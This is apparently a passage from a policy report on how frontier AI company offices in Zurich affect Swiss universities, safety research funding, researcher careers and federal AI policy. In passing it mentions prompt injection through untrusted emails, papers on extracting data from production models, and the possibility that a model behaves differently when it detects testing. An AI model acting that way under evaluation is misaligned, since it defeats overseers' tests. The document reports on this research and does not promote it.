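AI Sequrity began with the kind of contact that supporters of the offices hope for. Debenedetti wrote *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, the 2025 paper from Google and ETH, with Tramèr, Carlini, Terzis, Ilia Shumailov (then a researcher at Google DeepMind) and others. Their system tracks where each piece of data comes from as an agent works, so that text from an untrusted email can't control what the agent does next.

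Shumailov left Google DeepMind for AI Sequrity, and Debenedetti also joined while finishing a doctorate at ETH. The company offered software that sits between a customer's application and the language model and enforces security rules. In its sales pitch, the company told customers not to "trust the model provider to enforce the rules".

By June 2026, Sequrity had announced on its website, without giving a reason, that it was winding down. Customers may have preferred to get security from the model companies, the founders may have had better offers, or the company may have failed for an ordinary reason such as running out of money, as start-ups often do.

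Even if it had lasted, the benefit to Switzerland might have been small, because Debenedetti was the only one of the six people on the team page with a Swiss position. Four of the other five were at Imperial College London or Cambridge.

The closure puts Debenedetti back on the job market with an ETH doctorate, experience at Google and Meta, and a well-known paper on agent security. Frontier companies would be keen to hire someone with that background. Whether Debenedetti returns to a university, starts another company or joins one of the Zurich offices would be better evidence of the offices' effect than another lease announcement.

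### Who pays for the research

The laboratories at ETH and EPFL draw on public, charitable and company money at once.

| Funder | Kind of money | What it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss National Science Foundation | Public | A project grant to Tramèr and Aerni's doctoral research |
| armasuisse | Public, from defence | Debenedetti's doctoral research |
| ETH AI Center | University, partly from donors | Rando's doctoral fellowship |
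| Schmidt Sciences | Charitable | Research by Tramèr and by Flammarion |
| Open Philanthropy | Charitable | Research by Tramèr and Andriushchenko's doctorate |
| Google | Company | Awards to Tramèr and Flammarion, Andriushchenko's doctorate, and computing credits |
| Amazon | Company | An award to Tramèr |
| OpenAI | Company | Research credits |

The public pages mostly omit the sums, so the table can't show which kind of money matters most. But Tramèr's CV lists six grants from charitable or safety funders in 2024 alone, compared with one Swiss National Science Foundation project grant in 2023. The lists of awards add one prize each from Google and Amazon. So Tramèr's lab seems to rely more on safety charities than on the companies, and might struggle if those charities lost interest.

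Some of the charitable money comes from the technology industry. Schmidt Sciences spends the fortune of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Wendy Schmidt. Another of Tramèr's grants came from the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum helped to set up. The Forum is a non-profit that six companies support, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It has allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and testing in nearly three years, but its six supporters are among the richest companies in the world and could afford to give much more.

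At ETH's usual salaries, Google's 500,000-franc gift to the ETH AI Center would pay for six to ten years of a doctoral student's work, or about two doctorates. The gift is welcome but too small to change such a large centre much. Fellowships for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers are one of the centre's main pillars, according to the ETH Foundation's *Artificial intelligence*, a page that also asks for donations.

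Google's worldwide doctoral fellowships are one likely source of its support for three ETH doctoral researchers. On 12 November 2026, Google announced $13 million for the fellowships, including support for 148 new fellows in 38 countries, or at most about $88,000 each (Rojas, 2026, *Google backs 148 PhD fellows with $13 million for AI research*). Fellows also get computing power and a Google mentor. Netzwoche reported on the three ETH researchers in October, so their support must have come from an earlier round or another scheme.

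Such fellowships do not always fund safety research. Noci, an ETH doctoral student who received one in 2024, studies how large neural networks behave during training. This is basic research that could help people build better models or understand them. Google's gifts to ETH and EPFL could offset the loss of many safety researchers only if they were much larger or if more of them went to people like Andriushchenko.

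Non-cash support may be worth more than the cash. A mentor at Google can explain how engineers train a frontier model, and computing credits let students run tests that a Swiss grant might not cover. Bilanz lists free tokens, in effect free use of Claude, among Anthropic's methods of winning over Switzerland. These gifts cost the companies little and make students familiar with their products.

Shared posts are another way to combine company resources with academic independence. Polytechnique Insights' *El Mahdi El Mhamdi* describes El Mhamdi, a specialist in robust machine learning, as both an assistant professor at École Polytechnique near Paris and a research scientist at Google. A similar post in Zurich could keep someone teaching at ETH who would otherwise leave completely, though that person would still have a conflict of interest when judging Google's models. The closest Swiss example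 in these records is Tramèr's visiting year, which ended before most of the research described here.

### Whether company money shapes the research

The ETH laboratory's record gives little sign that this funding makes researchers avoid topics that annoy the companies, which is the usual worry about it. Tramèr and colleagues have published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* and *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, which both show how to extract information from companies' commercial models. Tramèr has also studied how models memorise their training data since at least 2021, before the 2024 awards from Google and Amazon, so the companies seem to have rewarded an existing line of research rather than prompted a new one.

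However, Carlini and other company researchers were co-authors from the start. If they influenced the choice of subject, they would have done so in conversations about interesting problems, which would not appear in any list of grants. A laboratory whose partners work on language-model security will naturally do a lot of research on it. It may do less research on topics for which company co-authors would be hard to find, such as whether AI companies keep their public promises.

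An interview that Google (2023) published supports this worry. In it, Wadsworth, a Google employee, praised Switzerland because joint projects between universities and businesses there are mostly "market-driven as opposed to state-initiated". Market-driven research works well for problems that customers will pay to solve, such as prompt injection, because banks don't want AI agents that follow instructions in strangers' emails, but there is much less of a market for evidence that a model should not have been released.

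Another participant, Behzadi, called ETH "one of the key reasons" behind Google's choices in Switzerland. Google's support for ETH is therefore partly an investment in Google's own future workforce. That support can still help students a lot, but Google has little reason to favour those who plan to work for a regulator.

Companies may influence researchers more by controlling access to their models than by giving grants. Independent researchers need that access to test the models, and the companies' rules forbid many kinds of attack. Aerni and colleagues avoided this problem by making only ordinary requests. A company that disliked a laboratory's results could refuse it credits or close its account, and other laboratories would notice. There is no sign that any company has done this to ETH or EPFL. But a government that wants independent tests might reasonably pay for the computing, or require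 companies to give qualified researchers access.

Swiss researchers have some protection from pressure by funders. The federal constitution guarantees freedom of research, and professors at ETH and EPFL are secure enough in their jobs that they can occasionally offend a donor. The joint paper names its funders, and its code is public, so others can check it for mistakes. Tramèr also has several funders, so he could lose Google's support and keep the laboratory open. Doctoral students are less protected, because a student who hopes to work for Anthropic in two years might hesitate to embarrass the company, whatever the university's rules are.

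### From six cases to a rate

Rando's job shows that joining a frontier company need not end a person's safety research, and Andriushchenko's career shows that funding from Google doesn't always lead to a job there. We would need many more cases to know what usually happens.

Two of Tramèr's students had taken jobs by early 2026, one of them at a frontier company. Even if these two were a random sample of Swiss safety students, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share who join such companies would run from about 1% to 99%.

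The case histories are also a biased sample, because the records leave out the strongest evidence for the critics and some of the strongest for the supporters. Someone who might have founded a second SPY Lab in 2022 but joined Google instead would now look like any other Google employee. So would someone who stayed in Switzerland only because of Google's office and who quietly helps ETH students every month.

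A more complete study would list everyone who has published a safety paper as a doctoral student at ETH or EPFL since about 2020 and look up where each of them works now. There might be a hundred such people, and their web pages would show where many of them work. The study would give the share who now work at frontier companies, though it couldn't establish what Rando would have done without an offer from Anthropic.

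## What company hiring does to universities, from studies elsewhere

No published study seems to isolate the effect of the Zurich offices on ETH or EPFL. Studies of similar hiring elsewhere, mostly in North America, found that companies recruit AI researchers early in their careers, that researchers who move to companies publish much less, and that students start fewer AI companies after their professors leave. There is also good evidence of gains, since inventors produce more in large technology clusters and Swiss firms near the border grew when they could hire more foreigners. The evidence of losses applies to Zurich somewhat better than the evidence of gains, but neither is specific to safety research.

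### Who moves to companies

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in Science in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America were going into industry by 2020, up from about 20% in the early 2000s. Companies also built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether companies' computing power drew people away or universities were training more people than they could employ.

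In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked American payroll records to the publications of 42,000 AI researchers. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Payroll records track this better than publication lists because they still include employees who have stopped writing papers.

The share of academic AI researchers under 40 who left for industry each year rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. At the 2021 rate, a laboratory of nine young researchers would lose one roughly every 20 months. Tramèr's laboratory at ETH is about that size, and two of its members took outside jobs in its first four years, so its turnover doesn't require an explanation specific to Zurich. About two thirds of EPFL's doctoral graduates work in industry, so companies evidently attract many Swiss-trained researchers even in fields where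 OpenAI doesn't recruit.

These trends don't show whether companies pull people out of universities or hire those who already wanted to leave. Some students, for example, may write AI papers because they hope to work at Google. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) avoids this problem by using data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that makes rejected papers and referees' scores public.

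Suppose referees give two papers the same middling score, and one editor accepts while the other rejects. The authors are probably about equally good, but one now has a better CV by luck. If that author is then more likely to join a company, the publication itself is probably the reason. Luck does seem to matter a lot at these conferences. In a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, another big AI conference, a second editor rejected 60% of the papers the first had accepted, according to Miserocchi and colleagues.

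One study followed about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. It compared accepted authors with rejected ones, giving more weight to rejected authors with similar referees' scores, age, education and earlier jobs. Among people not already at one of six big technology firms, acceptance raised the chance of moving to one by 3 percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. Acceptance helped male students get jobs at the big firms, and female students get tenure-track jobs, which can lead to a permanent professorship.

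The main weakness is that good papers usually get accepted. Before the weighting, a typical rejected paper scored around 4 out of 10 and a typical accepted one above 6, so the result relies heavily on a minority of authors whose papers were rejected despite good scores. The six firms are Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM, which leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic.

Still, this is decent evidence for the critics' belief that companies pull in people who might otherwise have stayed in research. It is much weaker evidence that the Zurich offices have this effect. An ETH doctoral student who gets a paper into ICLR becomes more visible to recruiters in California as well as in Zurich, and Miserocchi and colleagues didn't test whether a nearby office makes any difference.

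Companies also seem to prefer young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions, who were the most likely to move to industry according to Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues' *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025). *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a figure from that work: researchers about five years into their careers, with some of the most cited papers, were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than those ten years in with average citations.

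The figure comes from a statistical model based on nearly seven million papers. It compares two very different groups and doesn't measure how many people move. As a hypothetical example, if a veteran had a 1 in 2,000 chance of leaving in a given year, the young star's chance would be 1 in 20. The pattern still matters in a small field such as AI safety, because a good researcher might get a professorship and start a group about five years into their career.

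### What happens to their research

Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left a university for a company with researchers of the same age and field who moved between universities in the same year. This is fairer than comparing those who left with people who stayed in their jobs, since anyone who changes jobs is probably restless or in demand. The two groups' output had also followed similar paths before the move.

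Three years after the move, people who had gone to companies were 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year than those who had not, relative to the gap before the move. They wrote about 64% fewer papers. By this estimate, someone who would have written three papers a year at ETH would write about one at a company. They also obtained more than six times as many patents and earned 63% more.

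Miserocchi and colleagues reached a similar result with different data, from 89 computer science conferences and the online career profiles of about 150,000 authors. They compared people who joined one of the six big firms with people who took tenure-track jobs. After five years, the first group published about 57% fewer papers in total and 46% fewer on AI. Miserocchi and colleagues calculate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year worldwide in this way. They caution that this number could be too high, because some people may publish unusually often just before a move in the hope of being hired, or too low, because others may have been on their way to publishing even more.

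The effect on the quality of researchers' work is less clear. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that novelty and impact tend to fall after a move to industry. In an earlier, 2021 version of their research, citations rose at first, but the gain then faded. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the big firms went on to write more of the most highly cited AI papers, but fewer such papers in the rest of computer science. Both findings could be right if a few of the people who move write very influential papers while the average falls. Jurowetzki and colleagues also used publication records, which don't track researchers after they stop publishing.

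The typical recruit in Zurich is not much like the people in Akcigit's and Miserocchi's comparison groups. People who move to another university or get a tenure-track job have shown that they want an academic career and can have one. Most graduates can't, and only 15% of the published computer scientists who finished a doctorate in 2020 were in a tenure-track job three years later, compared with 26% of those who finished in 2005. A graduate choosing between Anthropic and a bank would probably have written few papers either way. The estimated losses therefore apply only to recruits who would otherwise have done independent research, who were 5 or 20 out of 60 in the earlier invented examples.

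Data from Akcigit and colleagues also suggest that at most about 30% of those who left academia had returned within five years, since about 70% were still in industry. That is half the rate in the more hopeful of those examples. Pay has also risen since 2021, when their data end, which probably makes returning harder. In 2021, the top 1% of AI researchers in American companies already earned about $1.9 million, compared with $392,000 for the top 1% in universities.

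### When professors leave

A professor who joins a company also stops teaching or teaches less. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, asked whether this makes students less likely to start AI companies. They identified 211 AI professors at North American universities who took company jobs or founded start-ups between 2004 and 2018, and looked at 504 founders of AI companies who had graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018.

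For each university and year, Gofman and Jin calculated the share of AI professors who had left. They checked whether universities produced fewer founders after losing more professors than usual, allowing for changes that affected all universities in the same year. When departures of tenured professors were one standard deviation higher, the number of AI founders who graduated four to six years later fell by nearly 5%. Those who did start companies raised about 20% ($1.66 million) less early funding on average.

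A university in decline might lose both professors and future founders, so Gofman and Jin also counted graduates' start-ups in other areas of information technology. Graduates founded as many of these as before, so general trouble at the university or in its city is unlikely to explain the fall in AI start-ups.

Departures reduced the number of founders a class produced mainly when professors left before the students arrived. Those who left one to three years before the class graduated had no clear effect, presumably because students had already learned something from them. The reduction was larger when the professor worked on deep learning, the approach behind modern AI, or came from a top-ten department. These patterns are consistent with students losing specialised knowledge. Gofman and Jin found no sign that the best doctoral students had started going elsewhere, judging by where the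 winners of prestigious fellowships enrolled.

In an early presentation, summarised in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), Gofman and Jin put the fall in founders at 13%, using data on 363 entrepreneurs. The later estimate of 5% is probably better because it uses more people, but the size of the change suggests that the exact number is unreliable. The version published in 2024 keeps the same general conclusion. The effect is also small in absolute terms. The average university in the sample produced about two AI founders every three years, so a 5% fall would mean one fewer founder every 30 years.

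ETH has more to lose from professors leaving than the average university does. Among the ETH AI Center's 29 founding professors, a one-standard-deviation increase in tenured departures would mean about one extra departure every three years. ETH computer science professors co-founded Invariant Labs, so a departure could plausibly mean one fewer safety start-up in Switzerland. But the founders of the OpenAI and Anthropic offices came from Google, not from professorships. Even if the offices began hiring professors in 2025, the first badly affected students would graduate around 2029 and typically start companies two years after that.

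Of the 211 professors, 70 kept their university affiliation. Gofman and Jin count them as departures along with everyone else, so their study doesn't show that students are unharmed when a professor spends half the week at Google, the kind of shared post some people favour as a compromise.

### What the rest of a city can gain

Supporters of the offices can cite Moretti (2021), *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, which followed 109,846 inventors in the United States. The ten largest computer science clusters contained 69% of the country's inventors in that field. Inventors who moved to a city with many others in their own field produced more and better patents.

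Moretti tests whether inventors do better in big clusters only because ambitious people, who would have done well anywhere, move there. Comparing the same inventors before and after they move removes differences in talent that stay constant over a career, but it doesn't help if people tend to move just as their careers are taking off. Moretti therefore also looks at Rochester, New York, where Kodak's decline shrank the local cluster. Inventors there who had never worked for Kodak and hadn't moved produced about a fifth fewer patents than similar inventors elsewhere, which is hard to explain by ambition.

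Patents are a poor measure of public knowledge, which makes this evidence hard to apply to Zurich. Researchers who move from universities to companies patent much more and publish much less, so the patent count could rise when someone leaves an ETH safety laboratory for Google. The new offices are also small. Anthropic's 20 or so AI developers add little to a cluster that already includes Google's research staff. Google's arrival in 2004 is more likely to have produced a Moretti effect than anything that happened in 2024.

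One useful study of skilled foreign workers comes from Switzerland itself. In 1999 the country signed an agreement with the European Union to let EU citizens work in Switzerland (American Economic Association, *Free movement and labor markets*, 2021). By 2004 it had fully opened its border regions to commuters from abroad. *The Abolition of Immigration Restrictions and the Performance of Firms and Workers* (Beerli, Ruffner and colleagues, 2021) studied the effects on Swiss firms and workers.

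Commuters from abroad work almost entirely close to the border, so the reform let a firm ten minutes inside Switzerland hire many more people, while one far inland gained hardly any new candidates. If firms near the border then changed more than firms further away, a nationwide boom can't be the reason. *The labor market effects of opening the border*, an earlier paper by Beerli and Peri on the same reform, found that employment of these commuters rose by 4 to 5 percentage points within ten minutes of the border. Most of the new arrivals were highly educated.

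Beerli and colleagues found that the wages of highly educated Swiss workers rose after the reform. Firms that depended on skilled staff grew, became more productive and innovated more, and new firms arrived. Swiss workers moved into the managerial jobs that this created. The gains came mainly from firms that had reported a shortage of skilled workers before the reform. Beerli and Peri also found that highly educated Swiss people became more likely to stay in the border regions. Supporters of the AI offices say they have the same effect in Zurich.

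The comparison may be flawed because Switzerland's agreements with the EU at that time also made trade easier, which may have helped firms near the border more than others. A bigger problem is that the reform gave existing Swiss employers more people to hire, whereas a new Anthropic office competes with them for the same people. The result would apply to an office that brought in researchers from abroad who later worked for other Swiss employers, but not well to one that hired its staff from ETH.

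The method may be more useful than the result, because someone could use it to compare how the careers of AI graduates from ETH and EPFL changed after 2024. ETH is much closer to the offices, so a sharper drop in independent research jobs among ETH graduates would suggest that the offices were the cause, while a similar drop among graduates of both universities would suggest that the cause was demand from companies everywhere. The comparison would need several years of data and would probably understate the offices' effect, since EPFL graduates can easily move to Zurich.

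### London and its public safety institute

DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2023 the British government created a taskforce on frontier AI with £100 million. Later that year the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and does its own safety research. So London had a leading AI company for about 13 years before it had a public employer of this kind.

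Several senior people then moved there from companies. Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind and worked at OpenAI before that, became the institute's research director and later its chief scientist. Jade Leung, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, became its chief technology officer. Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford professor who had also worked at Google DeepMind, joined to lead research on how AI affects society.

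People can't have joined the institute mainly for the money. It has advertised pay of up to about £145,000 for technical staff, which is high for the British civil service but low for a frontier company. That maximum is roughly 155,000 francs, little more than half the lowest salary Anthropic advertised for AI researchers in Zurich.

Some researchers will accept less money for more freedom. Sanders and Schneier cite evidence that companies that let researchers publish can hire them for about 20% less than those that don't. On Anthropic's lowest Zurich salary of 280,000 francs, that discount would be 56,000 francs. An ETH postdoc earns about 180,000 francs less than that salary, so freedom to publish would make up for only about a third of the gap. The institute could also offer its staff access to new models that university researchers seldom get, because leading companies had agreed in November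 2023 to let governments test models before release. Its senior posts came with influence over government policy.

The British case partly supports the argument for local offices. Irving could move from a company safety team to a government one without leaving London, and the institute had similar people nearby to recruit. Leung's move fits the argument less well, because OpenAI had announced its London office only a few months earlier. A government that offers interesting work can evidently recruit from companies with little presence in its capital.

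A rate can't be estimated from these three careers, and there seems to be no public count of how many people have left the institute for companies. Still, the prominent moves from companies into public safety work began when the government created jobs for people to take. Google DeepMind's presence alone had not created that route.

### How Zurich differs from these cases

Gofman and Jin studied professors, but most of the reported Swiss losses are graduates. If a laboratory head such as Tramèr left, ETH would also lose the training he gives his students, whereas when a student joins Anthropic, it mainly loses that student's own work. The difference shrinks if companies choose the graduates who would have become professors, as the results of Jurowetzki and colleagues suggest they often do. The damage to teaching would then come some years later, without a visible departure.

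Switzerland has no national institute that employs safety researchers on the scale of the British one. A researcher who leaves Google in Zurich to do independent safety work has to join one of a few university groups or small firms, or go abroad. American researchers have hundreds of universities to return to, so the share who return to universities in Switzerland could well be below three in ten. Because Switzerland has no such institute, the company offices can't hire away its staff, but they could make it more expensive to staff one later.

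The studies measure papers, patents, start-ups and wages, but none measures safety research separately. Akcigit and colleagues think universities are well placed to do long-term research on robustness, alignment and safety, which companies may neglect for commercial reasons. This opinion is reasonable, but their data can't test it because it doesn't distinguish safety researchers from other AI researchers.

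This could bias the results in either direction. Someone like Rando, who continued safety research at Anthropic, would count as a loss if they published less there. An ETH graduate who switched from safety to capabilities research would not count as a loss if they published just as often.

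## Switzerland's capacity to make AI policy, from public records

The main contact point for AI in the Swiss federal administration has the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to the Federal Chancellery's 2025 plan, *Weiterentwicklung der Koordination für den Einsatz von künstlicher Intelligenz in der Bundesverwaltung*. The government also has little money to expand this work, so it would probably be short of AI expertise even if OpenAI and Anthropic had never come to Zurich. The offices are more likely to matter for testing frontier models, because the companies pay very well for people who can do that.

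### Who handles AI in the federal administration

Switzerland has no central AI office. The Chancellery ruled out creating one in the short term and chose to strengthen an existing network, in which each office contributes what it knows.

| Federal body | Its part in AI policy |
|---|---|
| Federal Chancellery | Coordinates the government's own use of AI |
| Federal Statistical Office | Gives other offices technical advice through its data science centre |
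| Federal Office of Justice | Drafts the binding rules on AI |
| Federal Office of Communications (BAKOM) | Prepares voluntary measures and, with the foreign ministry, the Geneva summit |
| Federal Office for Cybersecurity | Protects the government's AI systems |

The staff at the contact point are coordinators. They set aside about 40% of their time for questions from other officials, which leaves one and a half posts to run the network, maintain a list of AI projects, publish guidance and organise events. The data science centre gives technical advice instead, and some other offices, such as the weather service MeteoSwiss, have used AI for years. The government must therefore have many more AI specialists than the contact point's two and a half posts, but the plan gives no total.

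A 2024 evaluation found that the network had too few resources. Questions about generative AI had overwhelmed it, and nobody had covered some important subjects. The Federal Chancellery doesn't list difficulty in filling posts among the network's problems. This is only weak evidence against blaming the companies, because an office with no money for new posts wouldn't find out whether it could fill them.

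In September 2026 the Chancellery had two million francs for measures to help federal offices use AI, and a tight budget forced it to postpone two of the eight it had planned, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bundesverwaltung streicht wegen knapper Mittel zwei von sechs KI-Massnahmen*. One of the two was a handbook on using AI systems. Two million francs is about what Anthropic's new Zurich offices would cost in rent for a year. The government's total AI budget was larger, since the departments and the Chancellery were running 116 AI projects at the time.

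The government can expand its technical staff when it decides to. The federal IT office grew by 487 full-time posts, or 45.8%, between 2020 and 2025, according to Netzwoche's *So stockt der Bund sein Informatikpersonal auf* (2026). About two thirds of those posts came from the defence ministry, which handed over its administrative IT in 2023. The office filled some of the remaining posts, roughly 160, while Google was hiring in Zurich. The Chancellery grew by 101 posts over the same period, but about 80% of them were transfers from other offices. These are general staffing figures, and general IT staff can't necessarily evaluate a language model.

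The Chancellery's plan does not list salaries for AI staff. Presumably few of them earn as much as 280,000 francs, the bottom of Anthropic's Zurich range, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

### What the new law requires officials to know

In February 2025 the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention mainly covers public authorities' use of AI, as Burkhalter explains in *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*. The government wants to amend existing laws sector by sector where it can, and to limit general rules to matters that affect fundamental rights, such as data protection.

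The Federal Council based its AI policy decision on BAKOM's *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz*, which drew on a survey of AI rules in 20 countries and on legal and economic analyses. According to the legal analysis, Swiss law already applies fully to AI, but ratifying the Council of Europe's AI convention would require some changes. BAKOM said that moving closer to the European Union's AI Act would have required far more legislation.

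The government originally wanted a draft of the law by the end of 2026, and now plans to open the public consultation in spring 2027. In October 2026 BAKOM also published a guide for companies and associations that want to write voluntary AI codes, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung*.

Most of this work calls for lawyers and people who know a particular sector. BAKOM found much the same problems everywhere: decisions that nobody can explain, data protection and discrimination. For example, an official checking whether a bank's AI discriminates when deciding who gets a loan needs to understand banking, anti-discrimination law and some statistics, but doesn't need to have trained a frontier model. The Zurich offices mostly recruit people to build multimodal models, so they seldom compete with the Federal Office of Justice for staff.

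The EU's AI Act places duties on the developers of the most capable models, so regulators need experts who understand those models to check compliance. Switzerland's narrower approach needs fewer of these experts. The shortage of experts may have made that approach more attractive, since governments tend to avoid laws they can't enforce, but there is no direct evidence of this.

### Whether a public body can test frontier models

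None of the eight measures in the Chancellery's *Umsetzungsplan KI-Teilstrategie* involves testing frontier models. They cover matters such as staff training, legal questions and an AI system for officials. But the plan concerns the government's own use of AI and excludes the army's critical systems, so it might well omit a testing team in the defence ministry, for example. It is therefore uncertain whether any federal office could test a frontier model for dangerous abilities in December 2026. Any office that can is much less visible than the British institute.

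ETH is also a public body, and Tramèr's laboratory there has tested models from several frontier companies. Those skills would be useful to a regulator, but finding out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon would also take biologists and, ideally, access to the model before its release.

The state's ability to test models therefore seems to depend partly on a few university groups. The Chancellery wants closer contact with researchers, including those at the Swiss National AI Institute run by ETH and EPFL, but officials are supposed to consult colleagues inside the administration first. That is sensible for procurement questions, but it may delay officials in reaching an outside expert when they have a technical question, such as one about prompt injection.

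The critics' best argument about policy is that each person who leaves Tramèr's laboratory for a company takes away about a ninth of one of the few Swiss teams that could advise the government on attacks against language models. The loss would not appear in any federal staffing figures, because none of these people worked for a ministry. The loss also doesn't depend much on the Zurich offices, since the companies' safety research jobs are mostly elsewhere.

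The need for testers could grow. In Digital Watch's *How Switzerland can shape AI in 2026*, Jovan Kurbalija, who writes about digital diplomacy, suggests that Switzerland could help define trustworthy AI and perhaps certify systems as an international verifier. Switzerland's neutrality would help, but the verifier would need permanent technical staff and would compete with Google DeepMind's Gemini Safety team to hire them.

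### Lobbying against an AI law

Swico, an association of more than 750 IT and internet firms, published the position paper *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Schweiz* in July 2024, while BAKOM was still working on its analysis. The paper argues that Switzerland doesn't need a separate AI law, because existing laws already cover most possible misuse and legislators can adjust them where necessary. It also warns that the EU's AI Act brings bureaucracy and uncertainty, and quotes the French president's criticism of the Act.

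The paper is clearly lobbying, but it is weak evidence about the frontier companies. It quotes the head of Google Switzerland, Christine Antlanger-Winter, calling AI the most profound technology of our generation. The quotation comes from a newspaper interview and isn't about regulation, so it doesn't show that Google helped to write the paper or agreed with it. Membership of Swico wouldn't show that either, because an association with 750 members needs positions that most of them can accept, and many of them buy AI rather than build it.

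The business federation economiesuisse takes a similar position. Its *KI in der Schweiz* (2026) opposes any AI-specific law, especially one modelled on the EU's. Its earlier *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* welcomed the government's February 2025 decision the day it was announced.

The government thus did roughly what the business associations had asked for. In Heimann's interview *«KI ist keine unaufhaltsame Naturgewalt»*, Angela Müller, a prominent advocate of AI regulation, attributes both this and Switzerland's slow progress to intensive lobbying. Her opinion deserves some weight because she follows Swiss AI policy closely, but as an advocate of regulation she also has a reason to blame lobbyists when it doesn't pass.

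Public lobbying records can show who had access to the government or put a case to it, but not whether anyone changed their mind. BAKOM's officials may have found Swico's paper convincing. They may equally have preferred small changes to existing laws from the start, since BAKOM's lawyers found that Swiss law already applied to AI. Swico may also have asked for something it already expected to get, in which case its paper would look successful without having changed anything.

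Public records can also miss influence. If a Google researcher told an official over coffee that a proposed safety test wouldn't work, and the official dropped it from a draft, there would probably be no trace. If an early draft changed after a company's submission, especially if the new wording matched the submission, that would be much better evidence of influence than a list of meetings.

Switzerland publishes the replies to consultations like the one due in spring 2027, so anyone will be able to see whether Google, OpenAI or Anthropic replies in its own name, what it asks for, and whether the government then changes the draft.

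### Access to parliament and officials

In autumn 2026, nearly 30 of the 246 members of the Swiss parliament formed a group on AI. Its president, Dominik Blunschy of the Centre party, says members need to understand the technology before they decide on its rules. The group plans to hold two events a year and to visit institutions and companies, according to Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026).

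The software company Salesforce and SwissAI, an association of AI users, support the group. Swiss members of parliament mostly have other jobs and few staff, so a company that explains AI to them well can become a regular source of information. None of the frontier companies with Zurich offices is named as a supporter, but their offices would be obvious places for a visit. A researcher who trains models could probably teach the members more than a sales team could, though the researcher's employer would have a stake in the rules.

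BAKOM runs the Plateforme Tripartite, where about 500 people from government, business, research and other groups discuss AI policy. Within it, a committee made up only of officials coordinates Swiss positions in international negotiations, according to the Bundeskanzlei. Company staff can therefore argue for their views on the platform, but they cannot sit on the committee that coordinates these positions.

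The companies' best-documented technical contribution is indirect. In 2025, Google and ETH researchers published a defence against prompt injection. Any federal office that wants an agent to read emails from the public can use the method without paying Google or asking its permission. The paper isn't advice to the government, and there is no sign yet that a federal office has used the method.

We did not check whether anyone from a Zurich AI office has privately advised BAKOM or moved to or from a federal job, so the lack of a named case here is not evidence that there are none. Professional profiles and federal appointment notices would be the obvious places to look.

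### The Geneva summit

Expertise in frontier AI would be most useful to the government in preparing for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. Members of every parliamentary group want the summit to focus on global AI risks, as Schurter reported in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (2026). They are asking the government to work towards minimum standards for the most capable models.

The government is more cautious. In November 2026 it rejected a motion calling for international rules on severe AI risks, although it partly shared the aim, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). A lack of experts may have contributed, but a summit host has plenty of diplomatic reasons to avoid committing itself seven months in advance.

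Negotiating minimum standards would require much more technical knowledge than the planned Swiss law does. Suppose a country proposes that developers must show that a model can't carry out a serious cyberattack. A negotiator would have to know whether any test can show this, how much the result depends on the tools the tester gives the model, and whether a model might behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Someone at Google DeepMind in Zurich could quickly explain all of this, but might also sincerely consider their employer's current practice a reasonable minimum.

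The government could reduce this problem by also consulting people at ETH or EPFL and companies that disagree with each other. It would still need officials who can follow the argument. BAKOM and the foreign ministry have run international negotiations on digital policy for years, so they are good at the diplomatic side.

### Digital sovereignty

The sovereignty argument against the offices is that Switzerland pays to train AI experts at ETH and EPFL who could build Swiss AI systems that the state could run and inspect itself. If they work for American firms instead, the state has to rent its technology from those firms and may have to accept their terms or the American government's decisions. The core of this argument comes from the NZZ, according to Netzwoche.

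The Swiss government takes the dependence seriously. In 2026 Beat Jans, a member of the government, vetoed a proposal for Amazon's cloud business to run part of the infrastructure behind the new electronic ID. Swiss IT Magazine reported that the government also plans a pilot in which 3,000 federal employees will use open-source office software alongside Microsoft's. The Chancellery wants to examine whether officials could use Apertus, the language model from ETH and EPFL. The Chancellery warns that without an internal system, staff will use services like ChatGPT anyway and may reveal official secrets.

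These projects support only part of the argument. Replacing office software or running an electronic ID takes good software and security engineers, and the Zurich AI offices employ few of them compared with the Swiss IT industry. But Apertus depends on a small number of people who know how to train large language models. If several of them left for Anthropic, the next version could be worse, and the government would lose its most obvious alternative to an American model.

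Supporters reply that a country can consult or hire experts who live nearby. One of them, Kurbalija, wants stronger partnerships between Swiss start-ups and the global technology firms in the region, and also regards sovereignty as an urgent question for Switzerland. The government could hardly recruit an expert from San Francisco, but the same person living in Zurich, perhaps with a Swiss partner, can take a job in Bern without moving.

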